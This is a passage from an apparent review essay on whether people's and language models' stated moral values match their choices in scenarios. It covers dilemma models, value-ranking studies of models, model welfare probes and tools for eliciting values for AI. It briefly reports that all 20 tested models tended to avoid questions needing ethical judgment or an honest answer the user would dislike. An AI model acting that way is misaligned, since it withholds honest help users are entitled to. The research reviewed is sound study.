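For both acts, the chance of acting is 0.30 higher when the benefits exceed the costs, so C is 0.30. The other two influences determine the remaining 0.70 of the person's decisions. When the costs exceed the benefits, the chance of acting is 0.14 if the norm forbids the act and 0.49 if the norm requires it. This difference of 0.35 is half of 0.70, so N is 0.50. Neither consequences nor norms determine the remaining 0.35 of decisions. The person acts in 40% of these (0.14 of all decisions) and does nothing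 in the other 60%, so I is 0.60.

With enough dilemmas, researchers can estimate the three numbers for each person. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study in which the retest correlations over a month were 0.81 for C and 0.84 for N, both high for scenario responses, but only 0.41 for I.

The group then compared these scores with dishonesty in a coin-flip task. In such tasks, people report the results of coin tosses that nobody else can check, and better results bring a larger reward. No single report proves a lie, but people who lie often will report more success than expected by chance. The researchers used eleven basic dilemmas in four versions each and registered their predictions in advance. Lying benefited the participants themselves in one study and served a greater good in the other.

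The larger set of observations showed that people who were more sensitive to moral norms in the dilemmas were less dishonest, as predicted. The dilemmas concern life and death rather than coin tosses, so the answers seem to reflect a broad respect for rules. The researchers also expected sensitivity to consequences to predict lying for the greater good, but it did not.

### What the labels mean

Even a score that predicts conduct may not measure what its name suggests. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, criticise labelling responses to dilemmas as utilitarian or deontological. They mainly target the *dual-process theory* of moral judgment, which holds that slow reasoning tends to produce utilitarian judgments and quick emotion tends to produce deontological ones. The mouse experiment had already raised a difficulty for this theory, because the students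 facing real mice made fewer deontological choices even though a real mouse should arouse more emotion than an imaginary one.

Quinlan and Cohen argue that the labels are justified only if three assumptions hold:

1. People use no kind of reasoning other than the two in the theory.
2. Each kind of reasoning always favours the same option.
3. People never make mistakes in applying it.

Half of a sample might pull the lever in a trolley problem because everyone answered at random, or because everyone reasoned in the same way and made many mistakes. The usual conclusion, though, is that half reasoned as utilitarians.

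Participants' explanations in the experiment with human shocks support the doubts about the first two assumptions. One person said that the pair had each other, while the third volunteer was already unlucky to be sitting alone. Someone who leaves the shock with the pair for this reason is thinking about how much people will suffer, but researchers would usually score the decision as deontological.

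The critique also covers the CNI model, which treats errors as a lack of moral concern. Suppose a person always wants the option with the better consequences but picks the wrong one in a tenth of cases. Their chance of acting is 0.9 when acting has the better consequences and 0.1 when it doesn't. The model scores their sensitivity to consequences (C) at 0.8 instead of 1, and attributes the rest to arbitrary preferences for action or inaction. If some people are more careless than others, part of the difference in their scores will reflect carelessness.

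These problems are more serious for theories of how people reason than for predictions of what they do. The norm score predicted honesty, whatever it measures. But researchers need to know what it measures to compare it with a stated principle. Otherwise, a low correlation may only mean that the score is mislabeled.

### What a scenario can stand in for

A response to one scenario is good evidence of how a person judges that case, which is often all a researcher needs. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) point out that few people ever have to decide whom to kill or save. But most people judge others who face hard choices, for example when they vote, and such judgments matter even if they don't predict what the person judging would do.

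A person's average response across many scenarios can also indicate a general tendency, such as respect for rules, that has some influence on conduct, but it predicts a single act poorly. Before researchers can use short scenarios to estimate how many people would act in a certain way, they need to test the scenarios against real choices involving the same kind of harm.

This does not make general statements a better guide to conduct. Van den Berg compared general moral values with several kinds of everyday behaviour and concluded that the values predict the behaviour poorly. He recommends measuring values within a specific context, which supports using scenarios that closely resemble the behaviour being studied.

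Conduct is also an imperfect measure of values. The people who kept most of their £20 may have believed that they ought to spend it, and most of those with the button in the quiz pressed it, although on average they rated the act as wrong. Money, time pressure and other people's presence all affect what someone does without necessarily changing what they think is right. Leaving these influences out of a scenario is a flaw if a researcher wants to predict behaviour, but it may be an advantage if the aim is to learn what people value.

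## The same comparison in language models

Researchers now put both kinds of question to language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. A model's stated preferences are its answers to general questions, such as whether truthfulness should take priority over privacy. Its revealed preferences are the priorities that best fit its choices in many scenarios.

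Studies of models avoid some of the practical limits of human studies. Huang and colleagues analysed about 107 scenario answers from each person, but they could put all 15,000 questions to most of their models in five wordings each. Researchers can also change only a single word in a question, or start a new conversation for each question so that earlier answers have no influence. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, recommend new conversations because models tend to keep their answers consistent within one. However, details such as which option comes first can strongly affect a model's answers, so asking thousands of questions may give a very precise measurement of something other than the model's values.

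### Forced and neutral answers

Mahajan and colleagues tested 24 models on 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy, justice and creativity. An earlier team, Chiu and colleagues, had taken the values from principles published by the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI. The comparison had three steps:

1. For the stated ranking, each model saw every pair of values in both orders and picked the one that should generally take priority. A value's score was the share of its comparisons that it won.
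2. For the revealed ranking, each model chose between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas, for instance as an AI system monitoring a clinical trial. Another model had labelled the values behind each action. The values behind the chosen action won a match against those behind the rejected one, and the matches gave each value an Elo rating.
3. The researchers converted both sets of scores to ranks and computed Spearman's ρ for each model, which makes it a profile correlation.

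They did this with three combinations of answer options.

| General questions | Dilemmas | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| "Equal" and "depends" allowed | Forced choice | Generally higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| "Equal" and "depends" allowed | "Equal" and "depends" allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

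With only 16 values, each correlation is imprecise. Fisher's method gives confidence intervals of about −0.33 to 0.63 for ρ = 0.2 and 0.31 to 0.89 for ρ = 0.7. But ρ rose across models, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

The researchers left neutral answers out of the rankings, which explains both the rise and the fall. Suppose a model consistently puts truthfulness above creativity but has no firm priority between privacy and justice. If it has to choose, it may pick privacy in seven questions out of ten because of their wording. Those choices raise privacy's rank but don't help predict what the model will do in a dilemma. If the model can answer "depends" and the researchers discard that answer, the arbitrary choices disappear. The ranking then reflects the model's firm priorities, which are more likely to affect its other choices.

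In the dilemmas, discarding neutral answers can remove nearly all the data. Some versions of Mistral's 8B model gave neutral answers to almost every dilemma. If a model is neutral in 98% of 3,000 dilemmas, only 60 are left to rank 16 values, and a few unusual cases can move a value several places. Those 60 are probably not typical either. A model may choose a side only when the details clearly favour one action, perhaps because a patient would otherwise die. It then chooses the values on that side, whatever priority it usually gives them. Forcing a choice also produces some arbitrary answers, but much of that noise averages out over 3,000 dilemmas.

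Discarding neutral answers also causes a problem in the general questions, where between 48% and 100% of a model's answers were neutral. If a model puts privacy above creativity and is neutral in every other pair that includes privacy, privacy gets a perfect score from one comparison with a low-ranked value. The 0.7 is therefore not proof that Llama has a complete ranking that forced choices had hidden.

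Mahajan and colleagues also gave each model its own stated ranking and told it to always choose the action supported by the highest-ranked value. This didn't reliably raise ρ. A few small models improved modestly, while the Claude models consistently got worse. Liu and colleagues (2025) had more success with shorter lists in *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*. According to Mahajan and colleagues, Liu's team's instructions improved alignment by about 23% for a set of three values but only about 4% for six.

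The strict rule may be part of the problem, because a model that ranks privacy just above protection must follow it by keeping a trivial secret even if somebody gets hurt. Departing from the ranking in such a case may be sensible.

Liu and colleagues also found that models favoured different values when they could write freely instead of picking an option. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, report a similar result in five small models, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They inferred values from the models' short decisions about everyday dilemmas, and again from the order of arguments in longer answers. The two sets of values correlated only weakly. A multiple-choice test may therefore be a poor guide to the values a model expresses in ordinary conversation.

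### Ten models with the same choices

Huang and colleagues compared questionnaire answers with scenario choices in ten models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 2.5 72B, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2, Seed 1.6 and GLM-4.5. The mean correlation was 0.32, slightly below the 0.41 for people.

In the scenarios, the models picked each of the ten values at almost identical overall rates, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair of models. Two models could have the same totals and still disagree on many individual questions.

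Because the totals are so similar, a model's questionnaire answers must correlate about as well with any other model's choices as with its own. We therefore can't tell from the 0.32 correlation whether a model's statements reveal anything specific to that model. As with people, the correlation may mostly reflect which values lead to practical advice.

When Huang and colleagues told four of the models to pick the option that best expressed a given value, the models picked the intended one 88.7% of the time on average, so the mismatch did not come from a failure to recognise the values. The questionnaire scores were also more sensitive to wording than the scenario choices were, so some of the mismatch may come from unstable questionnaire answers.

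### One principle and several cases

Gu and colleagues looked for contradictions between a principle and particular cases. They wrote 23 general questions, rephrased each ten times, and compared the answers with choices in scenarios that varied one detail at a time. For each principle, they calculated:

deviation = |share of scenario choices that follow the principle − share of general answers that endorse it|

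If a model endorses a principle every time and follows it in 60% of the scenarios, the deviation is 0.40. The average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. For moral dilemmas alone, it was 0.24 for GPT-4.1 and 0.42 for Gemini. The researchers had to leave out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it stayed neutral on about 84% of the general questions.

In one example, GPT-4.1 agreed that sacrificing one life to save five is morally acceptable. It also chose to make a self-driving car swerve into one person to save five pedestrians, but not into two people. Gu and colleagues count its choice not to swerve into two people as a deviation. A strict consequentialist would swerve, but the model had only accepted trading one life for five.

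Other pairs of questions match even less well. One general question is whether people care more about looks than money when choosing a partner, which is about human behaviour. The scenarios tell the model that it is Peter or Kate and ask whom it likes. Nottingham, who co-wrote *Mind the Gap*, objects to this kind of role-play in a blog post. The deviation scores probably overstate how often the models contradict their own principles.

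The dating scenarios are a better test of whether models can explain their choices. GPT-4.1 chose the more attractive partner when answering as Peter and the richer one when answering as Kate. When asked to justify Kate's choice, it mentioned compatibility and financial stability but not gender, although only gender had changed. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers similarly did not mention the position of the stockings.

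### Models' reports of their own weights

Models can do better when a researcher lists the considerations for them. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each character had random weights for five attributes, so a character might prefer low ceilings, for instance. The models saw 50 example choices per character but never the weights.

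The researchers then estimated the weights the models used in new choices and, in separate conversations, asked the models to report them. The reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Reports from versions of the models without this training correlated with the same weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense can't explain the result.

Further training on examples of correct reports raised the correlations to about 0.75 for characters that were not in those examples. It also raised them from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini when the models made choices for new characters and had to rely on their existing ideas of what those characters would want.

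These figures approach the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found for people choosing homes, although Plunkett and colleagues pooled all the characters in one correlation instead of averaging profiles. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected, because training them to choose like Macbeth may also have taught them to describe Macbeth's tastes. The choices also weren't moral ones. Blandfort and Pawar found a much lower figure, 0.04, which suggests that models may report accurately on a short list of attributes but not on their behaviour in general.

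### Stable averages and unstable choices

A model's choices can produce a ranking of values only if they are *transitive*, meaning that if the model judges A worse than B and B worse than C, it also judges A worse than C. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do large language models rank moral values?* on GPT-5.2 and versions of Llama 4, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. They showed the models pairs of moral violations from the MFV and asked which was worse.

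Each model judged six sets of violations, from severe to mild, with each pair presented in both orders. That made 60 sets of choices for the five models. The researchers read the probability of each answer from the model's output, so they didn't need to ask each question many times.

In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking matched the more probable answer in every pair. Only eight sets met this standard when each favoured answer had to have a probability of at least 90%, and six of those came from GPT-5.2. Reversing the order within the pairs changed the ranking, or whether a ranking existed, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one comparison, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and second mildest in the other.

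When the researchers averaged each model's answers over all its sets, four of the five models had a transitive ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty mildest, as most people rank them. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, however, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. Wasson and colleagues call the averaged order an artefact.

That may be too harsh. Different violations can reasonably produce different rankings, and averaging over both orders is a normal way to cancel a preference for the first option. The models also had to answer without reasoning first, which may have made them less consistent. Still, an average that matches none of the sets it came from may not predict the next choice well. The rankings by Mahajan and colleagues and the totals by Huang and colleagues, which combine thousands of choices, could have the same problem.

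Some other preferences are more consistent. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, to choose between outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies. Rankings fitted to some of the choices predicted about 94% of the others.

### Choices that the model has to carry out

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) argue that a choice in an imaginary dilemma is not a revealed preference, because it has no consequences. They had 20 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, choose between two tasks and then start on the one they picked. The more capable models had fewer circular preferences.

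All 20 models that Wang and colleagues tested tended to avoid questions that called for an ethical judgment or had an honest answer the user wouldn't like. A model could therefore rank truthfulness first and still choose an easier question when given the option. The researchers did not collect stated preferences, so their study can't show how often this happens.

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) compared stated preferences with several kinds of behaviour in five leading models, which it does not name. The models said which of 72 possible donation recipients they preferred. These preferences correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 with the models' later advice to users about where to donate.

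The preferences were much worse at predicting the quality of the models' work. When correct answers to reading questions would supposedly earn money for a recipient, two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear effect. The researchers found no effect on complex multi-step tasks. However, *Value Leakage* (2026) reports a task in which models' persistence depended on who would receive the donation.

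Language models show a similar gap in strategic games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated the weight models give to a partner's payoff and to the environment. The models gave both more weight in standard preference tests than in their choices during the games.

The high correlations for donation advice are therefore weak evidence about how models behave in general, because recommending a charity is close to repeating a preference for it, while working harder for that charity is a different kind of behaviour.

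### Agreement as evidence of preferences and welfare

Some researchers also use the comparison to study *welfare*, meaning how well or badly things go for someone. If it is usually good for someone to get what they prefer, a reliable measure of a model's preferences might indicate its welfare, provided it has any. Tagliabue and Dung (2025) tested this idea on three Claude models in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*.

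When first asked what they would like to talk about, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 often named consciousness, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 more often named AI and creativity. Each model then explored four virtual rooms containing letters from users. One room had letters on the model's favourite topics, and the others had coding problems, repetitive tasks or criticism of the model.

In some sessions, entering the model's favourite room cost ten times as much as entering the room with criticism. In others, the model received a payment for entering any room, but the payment for its favourite room was only a tenth of that for the room with criticism. The table shows the share of letters each model read in its favourite room, where choosing at random would give 25%.

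| Model | No coins | Favourite room costs most | Favourite room pays least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | about 20% |

Without coins, the two newer models' choices agreed with their stated interests, while Sonnet 3.7's did not. The effect of the coins is harder to interpret because the models had no use for them, and some collected coins by entering a room repeatedly without reading anything.

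Tagliabue and Dung also gave the models a questionnaire designed for humans, on topics such as autonomy and purpose in life. Opus 4's average score rose from 178 to 204, on a scale from 42 to 294, when it had to put its answers in a code block. Its answers were consistent within each version of the questionnaire even though the score changed between versions, so consistency alone doesn't show that a score reflects a stable state.

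A match between what a model says it likes and what it chooses is better evidence, because both may come from the same preference. But it is strongest as evidence when the two measures are independent, and a model's are less independent than they look. The same network, trained on the same text, produces both. If it has learned to write as an AI character who loves philosophy, it can make that character talk and act consistently, much as a novelist can.

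*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a pattern of internal activity in Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B that predicts which tasks the models choose. According to a summary by the research programme MATS, a pattern identified in the helpful assistant can also predict and steer the choices of an evil character with opposed preferences. These results are better evidence of a real mechanism than matching answers are. But they also suggest that a model's preferences depend on the character it is playing, so agreement within one role may not carry over to another.

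Whether agreement between a model's statements and choices shows that it has preferences depends partly on the definition. Wang and colleagues use "preference" to mean a disposition to choose one thing over another. By that definition, statements and choices are good evidence of preferences if they agree with each other and predict new choices. If a preference requires conscious experience, the same results don't settle whether the model has one, because a system without experience might produce them too.

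Disagreement between a model's statements and choices is not strong evidence against preferences either. People have values even though their statements and choices often disagree. Tagliabue and Dung also note that a model might have preferences but be unable to report them. They think their measures are more likely to miss welfare than to find it where there is none, but they assume from the start that the models are capable of welfare. Without that assumption, imitation could easily produce a false positive.

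## What weak agreement implies for eliciting values

A hospital that wants to allocate kidneys as the public would, or a company whose AI assistant has to act for its users, may find that the same people's stated moral preferences and scenario responses disagree. It then has to decide what to do with both sets of answers without waiting for psychologists to explain the disagreement.

### Four responses to a low correlation

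Suppose designers are writing a rule about lying for a system that will act on behalf of the woman who ticked "never permissible". However, she later approved of the man who lied to his neighbour's violent husband.

The designers could trust her verdict on the story, because the story gave her facts that the general question left out and the system will have to deal with cases rather than principles. But her responses to scenarios may also reflect influences she would reject, such as the order of the stories. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) gives further reasons why choices can be a poor guide to values: circumstances limit what people can do, one value may have to give way to another, and many people choose inconsistently when they are uncertain. A system that learns only from her choices will also learn the effects of these influences, limits, trade-offs and inconsistencies.

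The designers could instead treat her statement as a considered commitment. People often adopt principles to correct their own reactions. A manager who believes looks shouldn't matter in hiring but tends to favour attractive applicants would not want a hiring program to copy that tendency. People also expect more consistency in morals than in tastes. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) point out in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* that nobody criticises a diner for ordering pasta one day and pizza the next. Someone who calls capital punishment immoral one day and acceptable the next, without a reason, seems inconsistent. But a general statement may not express a commitment about the case at hand. Taken literally, the woman's "never" forbids the system to lie to the husband, and she would probably find that restriction appalling.

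Another possibility is to ask her to resolve the conflict herself, using the method John Rawls made famous as *reflective equilibrium*. A person goes back and forth between their judgments about cases, the principles they think govern those cases, and the theoretical reasons for accepting either, revising any of these until they all fit together. The woman might add an exception to her principle for protecting people from violence, or decide that the man should have kept the door shut. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite evidence that people sometimes change a judgment when they realise that it conflicts with a principle they endorse.

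However, where reflection ends can depend on where it starts, and whoever guides it can influence the outcome. The philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment endorsed different principles depending on the order in which they had read the trolley cases. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong add that unstable judgments are a poor basis for the method. If someone gives incompatible verdicts on the same act in the same circumstances, at least one is wrong, and there may be no independent way to tell which.

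Finally, the designers could conclude that the woman has no settled preference. She may never have thought about lying to protect someone until a researcher asked, and may have formed her view on the spot. Two questions could then lead her to two different views without either being a mistake. But a low correlation is weak evidence for this, because unreliable measures and vague questions also lower correlations. People are also rarely undecided about everything. In the kidney studies, they almost always gave the same answer to easy pairs of patients and wavered mainly over close calls.

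### Matching the remedy to the cause

Which response makes sense depends on why the two measures disagree.

| Cause | Typical sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Answers change on a retest, and many later change back | More items for each value, some of them repeated on another day |
| Abstraction | Both measures are stable, but people had different examples in mind when they answered the general questions | General questions about a specific context |
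| Missing trade-offs | People rate nearly everything as important, but the scenarios make them choose | Comparisons between values in both measures |
| Indeterminacy | People remain unsure after seeing their own answers and thinking about them | An option to say so |

Suppose the statements have a reliability of 0.80, the scenario scores 0.85, and the two correlate at 0.30. Correcting for unreliability raises the correlation only to 0.36, so adding more items would help little. The researcher could then ask the general questions again about a specific context, such as an assistant answering messages for its user. If the correlation rises to 0.60, the original questions were probably too abstract.

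Part of that rise, though, comes with a loss of generality. The more closely a general question resembles the scenarios, the better it predicts responses to them and the less useful it is for predicting anything else. Answers to a question about lying to violent husbands should predict verdicts on the story very well, but they won't help guide a system that fills in tax returns.

Noise and indeterminacy are harder to tell apart, because both make people change their answers. One test is to show people their conflicting answers. Someone who made a slip will usually correct it and keep to the correction. Another test is to improve one option slightly. If a person thinks two patients have exactly equal claims, an extra year of life for one of them should decide the choice. If the person still can't choose, they have no settled way of comparing the claims, rather than regarding them as equal.

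"Equal" and "I can't decide" should therefore be separate options. Researchers also need to report how they score these answers, because leaving neutral answers out of the rankings greatly changed the correlations for some language models.

### Looking for one moral theory per person

Rautenbach and Keet designed Genet, a system that lets users choose the moral theory a machine will follow. Most people don't know the philosophical name for their views, so they would need help choosing. *Developing a Tool for Eliciting Users' Moral Theories for Automated Moral Agents* (Seakgwa, 2024), a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, tested three prototypes that try to identify a user's preferred theory.

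The prototypes covered four theories: utilitarianism, deontology, egoism (the right act is the one that serves one's own interests) and divine command theory (the right act is the one God commands).

| Prototype | What people did | How it chose a theory | Theories assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Answered 34 general questions | Compared scores on scales for utilitarianism, egoism and divine command theory | 3 utilitarian |
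| Vignettes | Rated 31 scenarios adapted from the MFV | Used their scores for care, fairness and other values to predict how they would judge sacrificial dilemmas | 5 utilitarian, 4 deontological |
| Thought experiments | Picked a principle to apply to each case | Counted which principle they picked most often | 4 utilitarian, 2 deontological, 2 egoist |

The questionnaire had no scale for deontology. It treated a low score for utilitarianism as a sign of deontology, although a person can reject both.

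Seakgwa checked the results in three ways. Moral philosophers described their own views, and all participants rated an explicit statement of each theory and responded to seven new scenarios. Of the 40 people who tried a prototype, 20 completed everything. Most of those 20 were computer science students, and only two were moral philosophers. Both philosophers described themselves as some kind of utilitarian, and the prototypes classified them that way too. This is weak support, because the prototypes classified 12 of the 20 participants as utilitarian.

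The prototypes' scores rarely had a statistically significant correlation with the other two checks. One of the two significant results was a perfect correlation, but it came from only three people.

A prototype can't agree well with both checks if the checks don't agree with each other, so Seakgwa also correlated people's ratings of the explicit statements with their scenario scores. The "reported" column below gives his results.

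| Theory | Reported | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −0.04 | 0.06 |
| Deontology | 0.04 | 0.26 or 0.49 |
| Egoism | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Divine command theory | 0.67 | 0.61 |

The recalculation corrects an apparent labelling error in the scenario scores of the eight people who used the thought experiments. Some of their utilitarianism scores are 50%, which is impossible for a whole-number score out of nine. The column headed "deontology" contains ninths, so it probably holds the utilitarianism scores. Two of the other columns could hold the deontology scores, so the table gives a figure for each. The error seems to have affected the thesis's analysis, because the mislabelled scores reproduce its figure of 0.44 for egoism.

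Even after the correction, the statement of utilitarianism barely predicts the utilitarian scenario scores. But only one of the seven scenarios tested utilitarianism alone, and another counted towards either utilitarianism or deontology, depending on the answer. With so few scenarios and only 20 people, the 95% interval for the corrected figure runs from −0.39 to 0.49. Agreement was strongest for divine command theory, perhaps because people know whether they believe in a god whose commands settle moral questions.

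Seakgwa suggests that people who aren't philosophers probably have no single preferred moral theory, and Kahane and colleagues concluded the same from a much larger sample. This may well be true, though the thesis is too small to add much support. But a person with no single theory can still have settled preferences, such as firm views about lying, theft and the treatment of animals that don't all follow from one principle. Genet would have to put that person in a category that fits only some of their views, whereas a system that elicited each view separately would not.

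### Equal treatment in the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine website showed people pairs of accidents in which a self-driving car could not save everybody. The accidents varied along nine dimensions, including the number, age, sex and social status of the people at risk. The researchers used millions of visitors' choices to estimate how much each dimension counted. The results seemed to show that people wanted cars to favour the young over the old, women over men, and people of high status over people of low status.

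In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) objected that visitors had no way to ask for equal treatment. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how cars should be programmed, with a separate question for each of eight dimensions. About half had to say which group a car should save, and the others could also choose to treat both groups equally. On the question about men and women, 87.7% of those who had to pick a group saved the women, while 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so.

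These results are less contradictory than they look. A forced choice shows which way people lean, but not how strongly. If almost everyone slightly preferred saving women, almost everyone would save the women when forced to choose, but might still want cars to ignore sex.

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, who had run the Moral Machine, criticised the wording of the options. The options that favoured one group mentioned killing the other, while the equal option mentioned only treating both groups' lives equally. Awad and colleagues argued that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would have described the equal option just as accurately.

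Bigman and Gray had partly addressed this in a second study. The equal option now said the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for ignoring sex was still 92.6%. But on half the questions, support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than before, and 53.1% wanted cars to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it.

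Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from the website. After 13 decisions, visitors could use a slider for each dimension to show how much it should count. The middle position meant equal treatment. Each slider's starting position roughly matched the visitor's choices. The analysis covers 585,531 people who moved at least one slider.

Their final positions confirmed strong preferences for saving humans over animals, more people over fewer, the young over the old, and pedestrians who were crossing legally. For sex and fitness, the most common position was equal treatment. Only social status showed a clear gap between choices and explicit preferences. People had favoured high-status victims in their choices, but their slider positions favoured equality.

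The sliders may make people look more consistent than they are, because each one starts at the person's inferred preference. Someone who moves a slider halfway to the middle still seems to agree partly with the inference, but might have chosen equality if the slider had started in the middle. A fairer test would start some people's sliders in the middle or at random positions.

The two methods still disagree about age. About 80% of the people in Bigman and Gray's first study wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally, while the sliders showed a clear preference for the young. The three-option question has no answer for a mild preference, which a slider can record. The wording and the sliders' starting positions may have contributed too.

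The right way to handle weak agreement depends on the dimension. For social status, the explicit preference seems the better guide, because people would probably object to a car that acted on the bias in their choices. For age, a designer would need to ask people again, with neutral wording and a way to express mild preferences. Awad and colleagues suggest that people's preferences in this area may be fragmented and not yet settled.

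### Interviews about specific situations

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) argues that most attempts to collect values for AI produce statements too vague to use. One of its examples, from a public exercise in writing principles for a language model, is that the AI should always do the right thing. Hardly anyone would object to that principle, but it doesn't help the model decide what to do.

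One approach, which follows the philosopher Charles Taylor, defines values as criteria that people use to make choices and that matter for more than practical reasons. Someone choosing a restaurant for a meal with an old friend may want it to be open, and quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion is a value, because it reflects what the person cherishes about the friendship.

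Their method, Moral Graph Elicitation, uses a chatbot to interview people about what a model should pay attention to in a specific situation. They tried it with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive requests, including one for advice about abortion. The chatbot helped each participant turn their answer into a "values card". Instead of "freedom", for example, one card might be about whether the model can encourage the person to make her own choice without imposing an agenda, and another about whether it can help her find people with more life experience.

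Participants then judged which of two cards was wiser for the situation. Their judgments form a "moral graph", in which links lead from less wise values to wiser ones. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked near the top, although nobody had designated these women as experts.

A card is a good remedy for abstraction because it is specific enough to check a model's reply against. The evidence that the cards capture people's values is weaker. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89.1% of participants felt well represented and that 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value had not been voted the wisest. But Hall and colleagues found that many people will defend the opposite of an answer they gave if they believe it was their answer, so people might also endorse a card that a chatbot has subtly changed. A stronger test would show participants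 pairs of replies and check whether their own card predicts their preferences better than a stranger's card does.

Participants also said the interview had clarified what they cared about. That counts in its favour as a form of reflection, but it also means the interview may have shaped some of the values it recorded.

### What choices leave open

Suppose a person always picks doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, and all of them happen to be family doctors. An assistant that has seen only these choices can't tell whether the person wants clear explanations or family doctors. If it wrongly guesses family doctors, it may steer the person away from a specialist who explains things well.

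Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a test around this problem in *Deep Value Benchmark*. They showed language models 5, 20 or 40 choices by an invented user who always preferred one combination of a moral value and a superficial feature to another. For instance, the user might prefer an AI system that avoids harm and uses formal language to one that promotes justice and uses informal language. The model then had to predict the user's choice when the superficial features were swapped, so that the system that avoids harm used informal language and the one that promotes justice used formal language.

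Across nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the predictions followed the moral value only 30% of the time and the superficial feature the other 70%. Telling the models to go by the underlying value, without naming it, raised the 30% figure to just 33%. Letting them reason step by step lowered it to 25%.

In the examples, the value and the feature always occurred together, so both explained every choice perfectly, and these figures don't show that the models were wrong about the user. Forty such examples are no more informative than five, and the number of examples made almost no difference. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that following the value isn't always the reasonable prediction. But the results show what these models tended to assume when the choices fit both explanations, and that assumption could lead them to ignore a user's moral concerns.

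A researcher can fix this by varying the value and the feature independently, or by asking the user which of them mattered. When people were told which value a user preferred, they predicted in 91% of trials that the user would choose the option expressing it, although in that test the option also had the usual superficial feature. Stated preferences can be useful even when they correlate poorly with choices, because they can help decide between explanations that fit the choices equally well.

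*WeBuildAI* used both stated rules and choices in work with a service that transports donated food and has to balance efficiency against fairness between recipients. Participants could compare a model built from rules they had stated with one learned from their choices. The models then voted on the participants' behalf to produce a policy for the service.

Participants felt confident that their models represented their beliefs. As with the values cards, that confidence is worth having but doesn't show that the models were accurate. The comparison may be the more useful part of the procedure, since it lets people see how their rules would work in practice and notice unintended patterns in their choices.

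### Matching decisions and matching reasons

An assistant can recommend the option a person would have chosen, but base the recommendation on reasons the person rejects. It can also start from the person's values and recommend the opposite option. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people prefer an assistant that matches their choice or one that matches their values.

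They gave 121 people in the United States and Britain a 21-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire and showed them eight everyday dilemmas. In one, the person has to choose between a friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. If a participant scored higher on benevolence than on achievement, the researchers treated going to the party as the decision that matched the participant's values. That participant would then see advice from three AI advisors:

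| Advisor | Advice | Reason | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches decision and reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care about your friend | 31% |
| Matches decision only | Go to the party | Turning up makes you look competent and reliable | 29% |
| Matches reasons only | Stay at home | Caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself | 40% |

The last column shows how often people chose each type of advisor as the one they would want to ask, across all the dilemmas. They most often chose the type that shared their measured values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour.

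Park and colleagues suggest that people may seek advice partly to hear an alternative, and may be more open to one that appeals to what they care about. But the researchers inferred the "matching" decision from the questionnaire instead of asking participants what they would do. If the questionnaire predicted people's decisions correctly in only 55% of the dilemmas, the supposedly opposing advice would have matched their real decision in the other 45%. Such questionnaires predict choices weakly elsewhere, so this could explain part of the result. Asking participants for their own decision before showing them the advice would separate the two explanations.

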